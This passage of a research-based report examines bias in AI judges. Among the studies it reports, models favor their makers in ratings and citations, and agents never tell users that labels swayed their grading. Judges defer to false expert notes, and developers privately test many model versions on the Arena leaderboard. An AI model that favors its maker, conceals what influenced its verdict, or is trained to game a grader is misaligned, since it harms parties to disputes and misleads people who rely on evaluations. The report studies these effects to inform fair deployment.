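When Lehr and colleagues repeated the game through the interface that software developers use, GPT-4o's preference disappeared. The website apparently gives the model hidden instructions that begin by telling it that it is ChatGPT, while the developer interface does not. The researchers could therefore assign the model an identity themselves with a single line of instructions.

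GPT-4o favored GPT over Gemini 94% of the time when a line of text identified it as ChatGPT, and 0.2% of the time when the line identified it as Gemini. It also favored OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when identified as ChatGPT and 10% when identified as a rival model. Identity affected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash less. It favored Google over OpenAI 85% of the time under its real identity and 44% under a false one. The effect was weaker for preferences between the companies' chief executives. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under either identity, but by a smaller margin when identified as ChatGPT.

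A model's preference in a word game may not affect its decisions. Lehr and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate, on seven-point scales, a marketing job candidate, a security software proposal and a medical chatbot. The candidate praised one AI model and dismissed its rival, while the software and the chatbot each ran on one of the models. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings in the comparisons between GPT and Gemini.

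| What GPT-4o rated | As ChatGPT: GPT version | As ChatGPT: Gemini version | As Gemini: GPT version | As Gemini: Gemini version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | 5.17 | 4.98 | 5.05 | 5.12 |
| Security software | 5.74 | 5.62 | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Medical chatbot | 4.77 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.12 |

In every row, the other option gets the higher rating when the assigned identity changes. The two models rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher in 20 of 24 comparisons, GPT-4o in all 12 of its comparisons and Gemini in eight of 12. Gemini even rated a chatbot running on Claude as safer than one running on Gemini when its assigned identity was Gemini.

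The differences are mostly a fraction of a point, but the models' ratings vary so little that small gaps matter. Lehr and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen rating of the matching option would beat a randomly chosen rating of the other option 65.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. When they repeated half of the experiments with an added instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the figure was 64.9%. Deployers therefore have little reason to assume that adding such an instruction to their judge works.

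This is a behavior effect in the strict sense, since the model and the option stay the same and one line of instructions changes the rating. But that line told the model its own identity, not who had deployed it. Companies that deploy AI often blur this distinction by giving the model a brand name and telling it that the company built it. Lehr and colleagues did something similar when they told models that they were Kingo, an invented model, and found that they strongly preferred Kingo's equally fictional maker. That result comes from the word game, so nobody knows whether an "Acme Resolution Assistant" would favor Acme in a dispute.

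AI judges can change their scores when told that work is their own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. They described each set to the judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these descriptions were false. Sets labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 and sets labeled as another model's averaged 4.5, regardless of their true source. All ten judges gave higher scores to the sets they were told were their own. Since the labels named no company or product, a brand's reputation cannot explain the difference.

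### Do models protect their makers?

A model's bias toward its maker could matter if, for example, an AI company used its own model to decide customers' billing complaints. Two studies in 2026 tested whether models favor their makers when no one has assigned them a new identity.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper tested 21 models from seven AI companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 question templates, including ones for asking whether a story was accurate, whether the user should cancel a subscription, and how bad the company's conduct was on a scale from 0 to 10. Other models then scored how favorably each answer treated the company.

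A simple average would be misleading, because some models are more forgiving of everyone and some scandals are less serious. Finke and Casper therefore adjusted for the model, the story, the template and the scoring model. Partiality is the remaining difference in how a model treats its own maker. Zero means no favoritism, and 1 would mean that the model treated its maker as well as possible and everyone else as badly as possible.

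| Company | Partiality toward maker | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The figure for xAI corresponds to about 0.6 points on the study's five-point scoring scale, and OpenAI's to about 0.14 points. The results for Alibaba, Meta and Google rule out a bias toward the maker much larger than 0.02 points, so companies can evidently build models without this bias. The newest models also tended to be the least partial, though most differences between models from the same company were within the margin of error. That trend could be progress, but it could also arise because newer models may be better at recognizing a test.

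Anthropic's models show one way loyalty could affect a dispute. A keyword search suggested that they doubted whether a story was genuine in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies. A judge that was quicker to doubt evidence against its maker would favor the maker even if it applied every rule correctly. However, two of Anthropic's models were the only ones in the study that sometimes warned users about their connection to the company.

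The models that scored the answers showed no such partiality, but this is only partly reassuring. Their input identified the company in each story but not the model that had written the answer. They were also rating how favorable another model's answer was to the company, so a judge biased toward its maker had no obvious way to help it.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same bias in questions where the company's name should not matter. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's GPT showed no bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly less favorable when the company was Google.

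A model might reasonably take the investment question to be about that particular company's prospects. Betley and colleagues therefore also showed models a tweet that argued language models would never lead to human-level AI and tagged a company at the end. The user asked how likely it was that any company would succeed. The tag should have made no difference, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more optimistic when it named Anthropic. Gemini again leaned slightly against Google.

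In another experiment, a user with a job offer asked for research on how much it matters to have interesting work. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper about making dull jobs more meaningful in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant, so someone checking the citation would find nothing wrong. An AI adjudicator could similarly favor a party through the precedents it cites. GPT again showed no bias on this question, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

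Betley and colleagues developed most of these tests on Claude models, so the comparison may make Claude look worse than a neutral set of tests would. The bias toward Anthropic is still real on these questions. A model without this bias on the tests may have no preference for its maker, and could still let other preferences affect its answers.

Their grading experiment is closer to what an AI judge does. They asked two AI agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all the answers, but the researchers randomly labeled them in the file as coming from two older Claude models and two older GPT models. A fair grader would choose each label 25% of the time.

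Claude Code and Codex both preferred labels that named more capable models. On everyday questions, each also favored its own company's stronger model over the rival company's stronger model. On mathematics proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labeled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labeled GPT-4o in 26%, while Codex treated the two equally. When Betley and colleagues asked the agents to rate the models' abilities, the ratings did not match this pattern, which suggests that the agents were not simply choosing the model they believed was better. In the 500 runs evaluated for each agent, neither ever told the user that the labels had affected its choices.

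Telling the judge to open only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling it to open only the questions and answers removed the bias in both. An appeal to neutrality failed in the experiments by Lehr and colleagues, but these results suggest that an instruction can work if it keeps the judge from reading the biasing information.

### Is it favoritism or quality?

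In the grading experiment, one model wrote every answer, so a preference for a label could not reflect better answers. Outside such experiments, a model's high ratings of its own family may be accurate. Researchers have several ways to separate self-preference from differences in quality.

The most intuitive way to test whether a judge favors its own developer's models is to compare its scores with those of judges from other companies. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade how 24 models behaved under pressure, and Claude models scored highest. To check for favoritism, they had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro grade the same set of about 450 transcripts. On a five-point scale, the Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points above the others, compared with 0.39 for the GPT judge and 0.35 for the Gemini judge.

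Self-preference is the part of the gap that the outside judges do not share:

0.34 − (0.39 + 0.35) ⁄ 2 = −0.03.

On these raw scores, the Claude judge scored its own family slightly lower than the outside judges did. After Petrova and Burden adjusted for how generously each judge scored in general, the remaining bias was 0.01 points. They needed to adjust because the Claude judge's scores averaged 0.63 points higher than the GPT judge's. A developer that compared its own model's score from a lenient judge with a rival's score from a strict one could make its model look better even if neither judge favored its own family.

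This is good evidence that quality explains Claude's high ranking, but only if the outside judges are unbiased. If all three judges liked a style that Claude happens to use, their scores would reflect that preference as well as quality. Human ratings provide a partial check, since the Claude judge's scores on 50 transcripts had a correlation of 0.84 with them. Petrova and Burden report the test only for Claude, so it does not show whether GPT or Gemini favors models from its own family.

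Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. Each of their ten models chose 20 ideas for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and each judge scored the resulting sets without knowing who had chosen them. They modeled each score as

score = baseline + β × (1 if the set is the judge's own) + judge + source + set.

The judge term accounts for some judges being stricter than others, and the source term accounts for some models choosing better ideas. β is the self-preference that remains after both adjustments. The source term matters for Kimi K2.6, which scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, because nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly.

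With all ten judges, estimated self-preference (β) was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. Excluding two judges that gave almost every set similar scores reduced it to 0.003. Another version of the analysis kept all ten and allowed self-preference to vary by judge. The average effect was not significant, but the judges differed considerably, so a deployer could still choose one that favors its own work.

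Hard questions can also make a judge look biased when it is only uncertain, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* uses similar models' wrong answers as a baseline. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and another model's wrong answer 35% of the time. Only the 5-percentage-point difference is self-preference. Chae and colleagues cite an estimate by Roytburg and others that such uncertainty accounts for almost 90% of the self-preference in earlier measurements. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) instead compares only answers of about equal quality.

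Much larger effects have appeared in hiring. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) reports an experiment by Xu and colleagues with 2,245 profiles from 24 occupations. AI screeners favored applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality, with a bias of 67% to 82% depending on the model. Unlike the story sets, the applications contained a model's own prose, so the screeners may have favored a familiar style rather than themselves. Either way, an applicant who wrote with a different model would be at a disadvantage.

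### When the client asks for a different answer

The closest existing experiment to a judge under pressure from an interested party concerns auditing. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine models estimate account balances for a human auditor. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. A smaller reserve makes the client's profits look higher. The client gave two reasons for the difference but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million.

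After the model gave its estimate, it received a message from the client's chief financial officer, the partner in charge of the audit or a colleague, who called the estimate too high or too low but offered no new evidence. In some messages, the sender also hinted at a reward for the human auditor. The financial officer mentioned a job opening at the client and said the auditor would have a good chance if the audit went well, and the partner hinted at a promotion.

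Wang included a control that the experiment with retraining and shutdown notices lacked. Some messages replaced the hint with an irrelevant remark, such as news that the finance department was moving to another floor. Any difference between the two versions is therefore more likely to come from the hint than from the added text. The experiment used six accounts and 15 kinds of follow-up message, and produced 6,480 responses to follow-ups.

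None of the nine models yielded significantly to the client's request for a lower estimate. The hint of a job made the models yield less, and nearly all of them responded by referring the matter to someone more senior at the audit firm. Human auditors have often done worse. Wang cites studies in which auditors proposed smaller corrections under pressure from a client and became more lenient when they had a reason to keep the client's business.

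The models did sometimes yield, mostly to the partner or the colleague inside the audit firm, and mostly by making their estimates more cautious. Only two models, both open-weight, significantly lowered their estimates when the partner asked. The partner resembles a deployer more than the client does, because the partner's firm uses the model. However, a partner is supposed to review the work, so giving some weight to the partner's view is not necessarily a sign of bias.

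Wang's result is the strongest evidence against a behavior effect, but it involves pressure that an auditor's training would warn against. The client disputed a figure without evidence or hinted at a reward, and professional rules cover both. A company that deploys an AI judge doesn't need to send such a message. The judge's instructions might just mention whose dispute service it is, which breaks no rule. Wang also did not give the client any power to choose or replace the model.

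An experiment with appeals against criminal convictions provides more contrary evidence. *Judge AI* (2026) varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the conviction. The GPT model followed precedent, and its decisions did not differ significantly between sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. This suggests that a model can set aside an irrelevant fact about a party, though sympathy for a defendant differs from an interest in pleasing the organization that runs the court.

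A direct test would give the same model the same disputes and change only the sentence that says whether the company, the customer or a neutral body retains the judge. A fourth version would use an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead, and repeated runs would measure how much the verdicts vary by chance. If the company and customer versions gave different verdicts in 10% of cases, researchers would need about 640 disputes, far more than the 99 Lemon disputes, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point shift in the company's win rate.

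## How can a deployer's instructions, case files and training data tilt its judge?

An AI judge can favor its deployer without being told whom it serves. The deployer usually writes the instructions and assembles the case file, and sometimes supplies the training data. Any of these can shift verdicts, even when the deployer only wants to write clear rules, give the judge useful background or have it learn from past cases.

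### Who has to prove what

Suppose a customer of a payment app disputes a $400 transfer. It came from her phone with the correct PIN, but at 3 a.m. and to someone she had never paid before. She reported it within the hour and says a houseguest had seen her type the PIN. The judge concludes that she and the guest are equally likely to have made the transfer.

If the instructions require the claimant to prove fraud, she loses because she has not shown that fraud is more likely than not. If they require the company to prove authorization, she wins because the company has not shown that authorization is more likely than not. The facts are the same, and the judge follows its instructions correctly in both cases.

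Courts need such a rule because they cannot leave a case undecided. As *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains, the burden of proof settles who loses when the evidence is insufficient or contradictory. Each party usually has to prove its own claims, with exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers. For example, the U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* section requires the financial institution to prove that the customer authorized an electronic transfer. Someone writing instructions for the app's judge could easily use the general rule without knowing about this exception.

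Moving the burden of proof can reverse a human judge's decision too. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005, text on FindLaw), parents challenged a school district's plan for their disabled son. The hearing judge put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court said the burden belonged to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the party seeking relief. Justice Ginsburg dissented, partly because the district had better access to the relevant information. A payment company has a similar advantage because it holds the login records.

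The Court also remarked that very few cases are evenly balanced. If "prove" means "show to be more likely than not", the burden matters only when the judge puts the chance of authorization at exactly 50%. But suppose the instructions ask for "clear proof" and the judge takes that to mean 75% certainty. A customer who bears the burden then wins only if the chance of authorization is below 25%, and a company that bears it wins only if the chance is above 75%. Between those figures, whoever bears the burden loses. Asking for clear proof, which may look like ordinary caution, therefore makes it matter much more who bears the burden.

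Nobody appears to have measured how often moving the burden of proof changes an AI judge's verdicts across many disputes. It could matter less than the example suggests, because AI judges don't always recognize that the evidence is balanced. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models factual claims with evidence for and against them. The instructions explained when to answer "conflicting", but the models still picked a side on 21% to 48% of the claims the dataset labeled as conflicting. When asked separately, two of the models recognized the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. A judge that behaved this way in a dispute would sometimes choose a winner before the burden of proof came into play.

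Smaller changes in wording can also alter a judge's verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning, one asking for "an impartial judge" and the other for a "fair and unbiased evaluator" who works step by step. Across two judge models and ten questions, switching prompts reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The test is small and does not show that either wording favored a particular side. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that rubric changes that pass benchmark checks can still tilt a judge's verdicts, and that the tilt can carry over into models trained on those verdicts.

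Some judges barely respond to their instructions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of a grading criterion while keeping the answer the same, which should have reversed the verdict. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for another. This limits how far a deployer can steer such a judge, but it does little to protect the other party, because the model often missed changes in the evidence as well. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and reversed the answer, it changed its verdict only 38% of the time.

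### When the file includes the company's first decision

A customer who brings a dispute has usually already complained to the company and been refused. The company may include that refusal in the case file as background. Two experiments suggest that this makes it harder for the judge to reach a different conclusion.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them score 20 texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 attempted evaluations. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a previous score. That score was picked at random from the range below the passing mark of 4, so it contained no information about quality. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by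 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

The same team then tested GPT-4.1 on real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. An older model had labeled 222 of the messages incorrectly. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it did not see the old label and 25 when it did. Telling the model only that this was a second review made almost no difference, so the old label, or the note that contained it, probably caused the drop. If a company's appeals process works the same way, letting the second judge see the first decision could nearly halve the number of mistakes it corrects.

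Even a judge that can check the facts for itself can be influenced in this way. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. In one task, an AI agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99. The researchers then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and found that it failed. The judge again confirmed that the records were there, but this time it failed the work, with a confidence of 0.70. It explained, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

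Across four judge models and five sets of tasks, such notes overturned up to 40% of the verdicts the judge had gotten right without them. Brown and colleagues found that 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' reversals resembled the database case, in which the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open-weight models more often stopped investigating too soon or invented a reason to agree.

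The note's effect depended on its content and position. A note that named a source but made no claim about the work had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length. Claims attributed to an expert had more effect than claims attributed to another AI judge. The note had about twice as much effect in the judge's main instructions, or in a message at the end, as in the middle of the record. A deployer writes the main instructions, while the customer's account is usually part of the record.

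Neither experiment involved a company and a customer, so applying the results to disputes is an inference. In disputes, the effect would probably work against customers, because they rarely dispute decisions in their favor, so the first decision in the file will nearly always be a refusal. In the experiments, the note overturned 18% of one Claude model's correct verdicts. Suppose customers deserve to win 20 of 100 disputes, and the judge would decide them all correctly without seeing the refusal. At that rate, customers would lose three or four of the 20.

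But a first decision can also be useful evidence, because the company's staff may have noticed something the judge would miss. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the note led the same Claude model to correct 30% of the verdicts it had gotten wrong. About a third of the corrections they examined came from better investigation. Warning the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the helpful ones from 30% to 12%. When Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 false labels for messages that the old system had classified correctly, a similar warning prevented the loss of accuracy, but it did not reduce the effect of previous scores on the one text they used to test this.

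### Past cases as examples

A company may also show its judge similar past cases to keep decisions consistent. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this practice with 65 requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar benefits. They chose requests that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it in three of six tries. Yao and colleagues then showed the model three near-copies of the request with weaker grounds for a refund. DeepSeek approved the guest's request in none of six tries when the record listed the near-copies as denied by the company, and in all six when it listed them as approved.

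The table shows how much the approval rate changed, in percentage points, across all 65 requests. The middle column compares past cases marked "approve" with the same cases marked "deny". The last column compares past cases that deserved approval with ones that deserved denial, with no decision shown for either.

| Model | Effect of "approve" labels | Effect of stronger past cases |
|---|---|---|
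| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |

Four of the seven models tended to repeat the recorded decisions. If a company has been refusing too many refunds, a judge running on one of these models could continue the pattern. Telling DeepSeek that the records might be wrong reduced the effect from 39 points to 22. The largest Claude and GPT models did not repeat the recorded decisions, so a deployer could avoid this problem by choosing one of those.

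All seven models were less likely to approve a request after seeing stronger ones. Having only ten minutes of hot water seems like a minor inconvenience compared with having no running water. A company could therefore make its judge stricter by showing it only the most serious complaints the company had paid, even without saying how it decided them.

These effects are probably larger than most companies would see, because the requests were designed to be close calls and the past cases were near-copies of them. When Yao and colleagues instead gave DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the labels fell to 6 points and was no longer significant.

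### How training can turn 60–40 into 58 to 1

Past cases in a prompt affect only the decisions made with that prompt, but training changes the model itself and can greatly amplify a small bias in the data.

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers, r_A and r_B, predicts how often labelers will choose A:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Suppose A and B are two equally sound decisions in a close dispute, and A favors the company. The labelers might work in the company's claims department and choose A 60% of the time because it fits the policies they know. If g is the gap r_A − r_B, training minimizes

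−0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g).

The minimum is where σ(g) = 0.6, so g = ln(0.6 ⁄ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that, in general, this kind of training matches the predicted preferences to how often labelers chose each answer. At this stage, the reward model has copied the labelers' lean without exaggerating it.

The developer then trains a second model, perhaps one that will decide disputes, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the second model from straying too far from how it behaved at the start. If π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one, training maximizes

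average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is a standard measure of how much the two models' answers differ and β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ⁄ β). Dividing the probability of A by that of B gives

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(g ⁄ β).

With g = ln 1.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that initially chose A and B equally often would now choose the company's side about 98% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives the same multiplier for systematic biases in people's ratings, using λ for the penalty weight.

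The lean grows because the second model receives only the reward model's scores, which rank A above B in every such dispute, although 40% of the labelers would have chosen B. With a weak penalty, the second model does best by choosing the higher-scoring answer almost every time. The table shows the multiplier for other values.

| Labelers' preference for the company | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
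| 51 to 49 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 55 to 45 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 60 to 40 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The reward model has enough data to learn the 60–40 split accurately, and it applies the same gap to new disputes.
- The two decisions are equally good in every other way. If the labelers also reward accuracy, a clearly better decision for the customer can still score higher.
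- Training reaches the best possible solution. In practice developers usually stop earlier, which makes the change smaller.
- Nobody rescales the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

The multiplier also applies to the model's starting odds. If the model favored the customer by 10 to 1 at first, it would end up favoring the company by about 6 to 1.

According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), this kind of training strengthens an unwanted behavior when answers showing it earn higher rewards, with the highest rewards counting most. If labelers reliably reward accurate answers, training need not make the problem worse. The same analysis should apply to a lean toward companies, but no experiment appears to have measured this amplification in a model that decides disputes. The 58-to-1 figure is calculated from the formula, not observed.

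### Learning from past awards

A developer can also train a judge to reproduce past decisions, as the American Arbitration Association did with its construction awards. If companies won those cases because they were right, the judge should learn to rule for them. But if they won partly because they could choose favorable arbitrators, the judge may also learn those arbitrators' tendency to favor companies.

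A model trained on past decisions could inherit a large lean. In brokerage arbitration, the average award is 53% of the amount requested, while Egan and colleagues estimated that it would be 61% if arbitrators were appointed at random. A model that perfectly imitated past awards would also average 53%, so brokerage firms would keep the benefit of having chosen their arbitrators even if they had no say in choosing the model. The model would also appear highly accurate when tested against other past awards.

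Settlements could add to the problem. If a company settles the cases it expects to lose, the remaining awards will include few strong claims against it. A model trained on those awards might learn that a certain type of claim usually fails, when the strongest claims of that type were settled.

This argument rests on reasoning about how imitation works, and no one appears to have tested it by training a judge on awards from a biased forum. Yao and colleagues' experiments show only that some models repeat past decisions in their prompts. A developer can have experts correct the awards before training, or train the model on the arbitrators' reasoning and the law as well as on who won.

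### Learning only from appeals

Appeals are a convenient way for developers to find a judge's mistakes so they can correct them. But a party appeals only if it can afford to and thinks the case is worth the trouble. A company with a legal department may appeal most of its wrongful losses, while a customer who has lost $60 may give up.

Suppose a judge makes 100 mistakes, half against the company and half against customers. The company appeals 80% of the mistakes against it, customers appeal 10% of those against them, and every appeal succeeds. The developer then has 40 corrections that favor the company and five that favor customers. Each correction is right, but a judge trained on all 45 learns that it has been too hard on companies.

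If the developer keeps retraining the judge this way, the lean could continue to grow. Let E_c be the number of mistakes against the company and E_k the number against customers. If every correction has the same influence, the judge stops shifting when

0.8 × E_c = 0.1 × E_k.

At that point the judge makes eight times as many mistakes against customers as against the company. The developer would see equal numbers of successful appeals from both sides and might conclude that it was fair.

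This argument also rests on reasoning, and its appeal rates are invented. Real corrections might teach the judge specific points of law that help both sides, rather than just making it favor one. The judge could even come to favor customers if appeals were free and took a few clicks, because many customers might then appeal while the company ignored its small losses.

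## What happens when AI developers choose who grades their models?

Besides biasing the judge, a developer that wants a good grade can influence who tests its models, what those testers see and which results the public hears about. Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models and internal data, and some also take money from them. Buyers and regulators rely on the results because they usually cannot run the same tests themselves.

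The Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2025 it started selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. A Chinese news report, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026), said that investors valued it at $3.1 billion that October. When the Arena announced the investment, it said that the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on that role.

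The Arena uses human voters as judges, not AI systems. But it depends on companies whose products it ranks, and those companies have some of the same powers over it that a deployer has over an AI judge.

### Testing 27 versions before a release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the Arena let some developers test several unnamed versions of a model at once and see the scores privately. The Arena published a score only if the developer released that version.

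Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. They found one from Reka, a small startup, and none from university labs.

The Llama 4 model that Meta entered on the public leaderboard also differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

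In its first reply to Singh and colleagues, the Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer released. As Willison objected, this did not address their main point. A developer that has seen 27 scores can release the best-scoring version, and nobody outside learns about the other 26.

### How much does picking the best version help?

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests 20 versions and keeps the best, and found a gain of about 50 points. If the Arena's scores work like the Elo ratings used in chess, a lead of d points means that voters prefer the leading model with probability

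1 ⁄ (1 + 10^(−d ⁄ 400)).

A 50-point lead gives a model a 57% chance of winning a vote against an otherwise equal one. The Arena replied that the real gain was only about 11 points, or a 52% chance of winning, after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrank to zero as new votes came in.

These two estimates measure different things. One version can outscore another because of chance in the votes or because voters prefer it. A lead due to chance fades with new votes while one due to preference lasts, so the Arena's 11 points must estimate the effect of chance alone. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that also differed in quality, and the part of the gain that comes from quality would last.

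The size of that part depends on how much the versions differ, which Singh and colleagues had to assume. The best of 20 random draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. Their paper's summary of findings gives a gain of 100 points from ten versions, which would require a standard deviation of about 65 points. The Arena was right that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary assumption.

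Singh and colleagues also ran two small tests on the real site:

| What they submitted | Scores | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

The Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a developer that can choose between scores benefits from noise until new votes correct it. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would start about 22 points too high. The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to explain by chance, but it comes from a single pair, and Singh and colleagues chose to show the extremes of the scores.

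The Arena also argued that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true if the voters want what buyers want. But each test also gives a developer data, which it can use to learn what appeals to Arena voters in particular. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. When the researchers replaced 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

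The Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but that correlation could weaken once developers start training for one of them. The experiment is better evidence that a developer can train a model to score well with a particular AI judge.

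Another of their disagreements is mostly about how to count open models. The Arena accused Singh and colleagues of putting the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from models whose developers release only the weights (29.7%). Together these make 38.6%, close to the Arena's figure.

Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that users rarely saw one of Cohere's models. The Arena said it had always let any developer test as many versions as it had the capacity to host, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

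### What has the Arena changed?

Singh and colleagues sent the Arena five recommendations before publishing. The table compares these recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as they stood in October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers still get these scores privately and can withdraw a version during testing |
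| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show users the models whose scores are least certain | Models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | The Arena keeps a public list |

The Arena has made other changes to address luck and substitution. If it tested a model before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score published at an early release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and the Arena removes the model if it differs. This should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. Once the Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or suppress the score.

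Developers can still test many versions and release the one voters like best. New votes will confirm that voters like it, but they won't show how many versions the developer tried.

Selling evaluations has also given the Arena a larger financial interest in pleasing developers than it had when Singh and colleagues collected their data. There is no evidence that paying customers get better scores. It is hard for anyone to sell voters' verdicts because voters do not see which model they are judging, but the Arena could favor a customer by giving it more tests or more data.

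### Who had seen the answers to FrontierMath?

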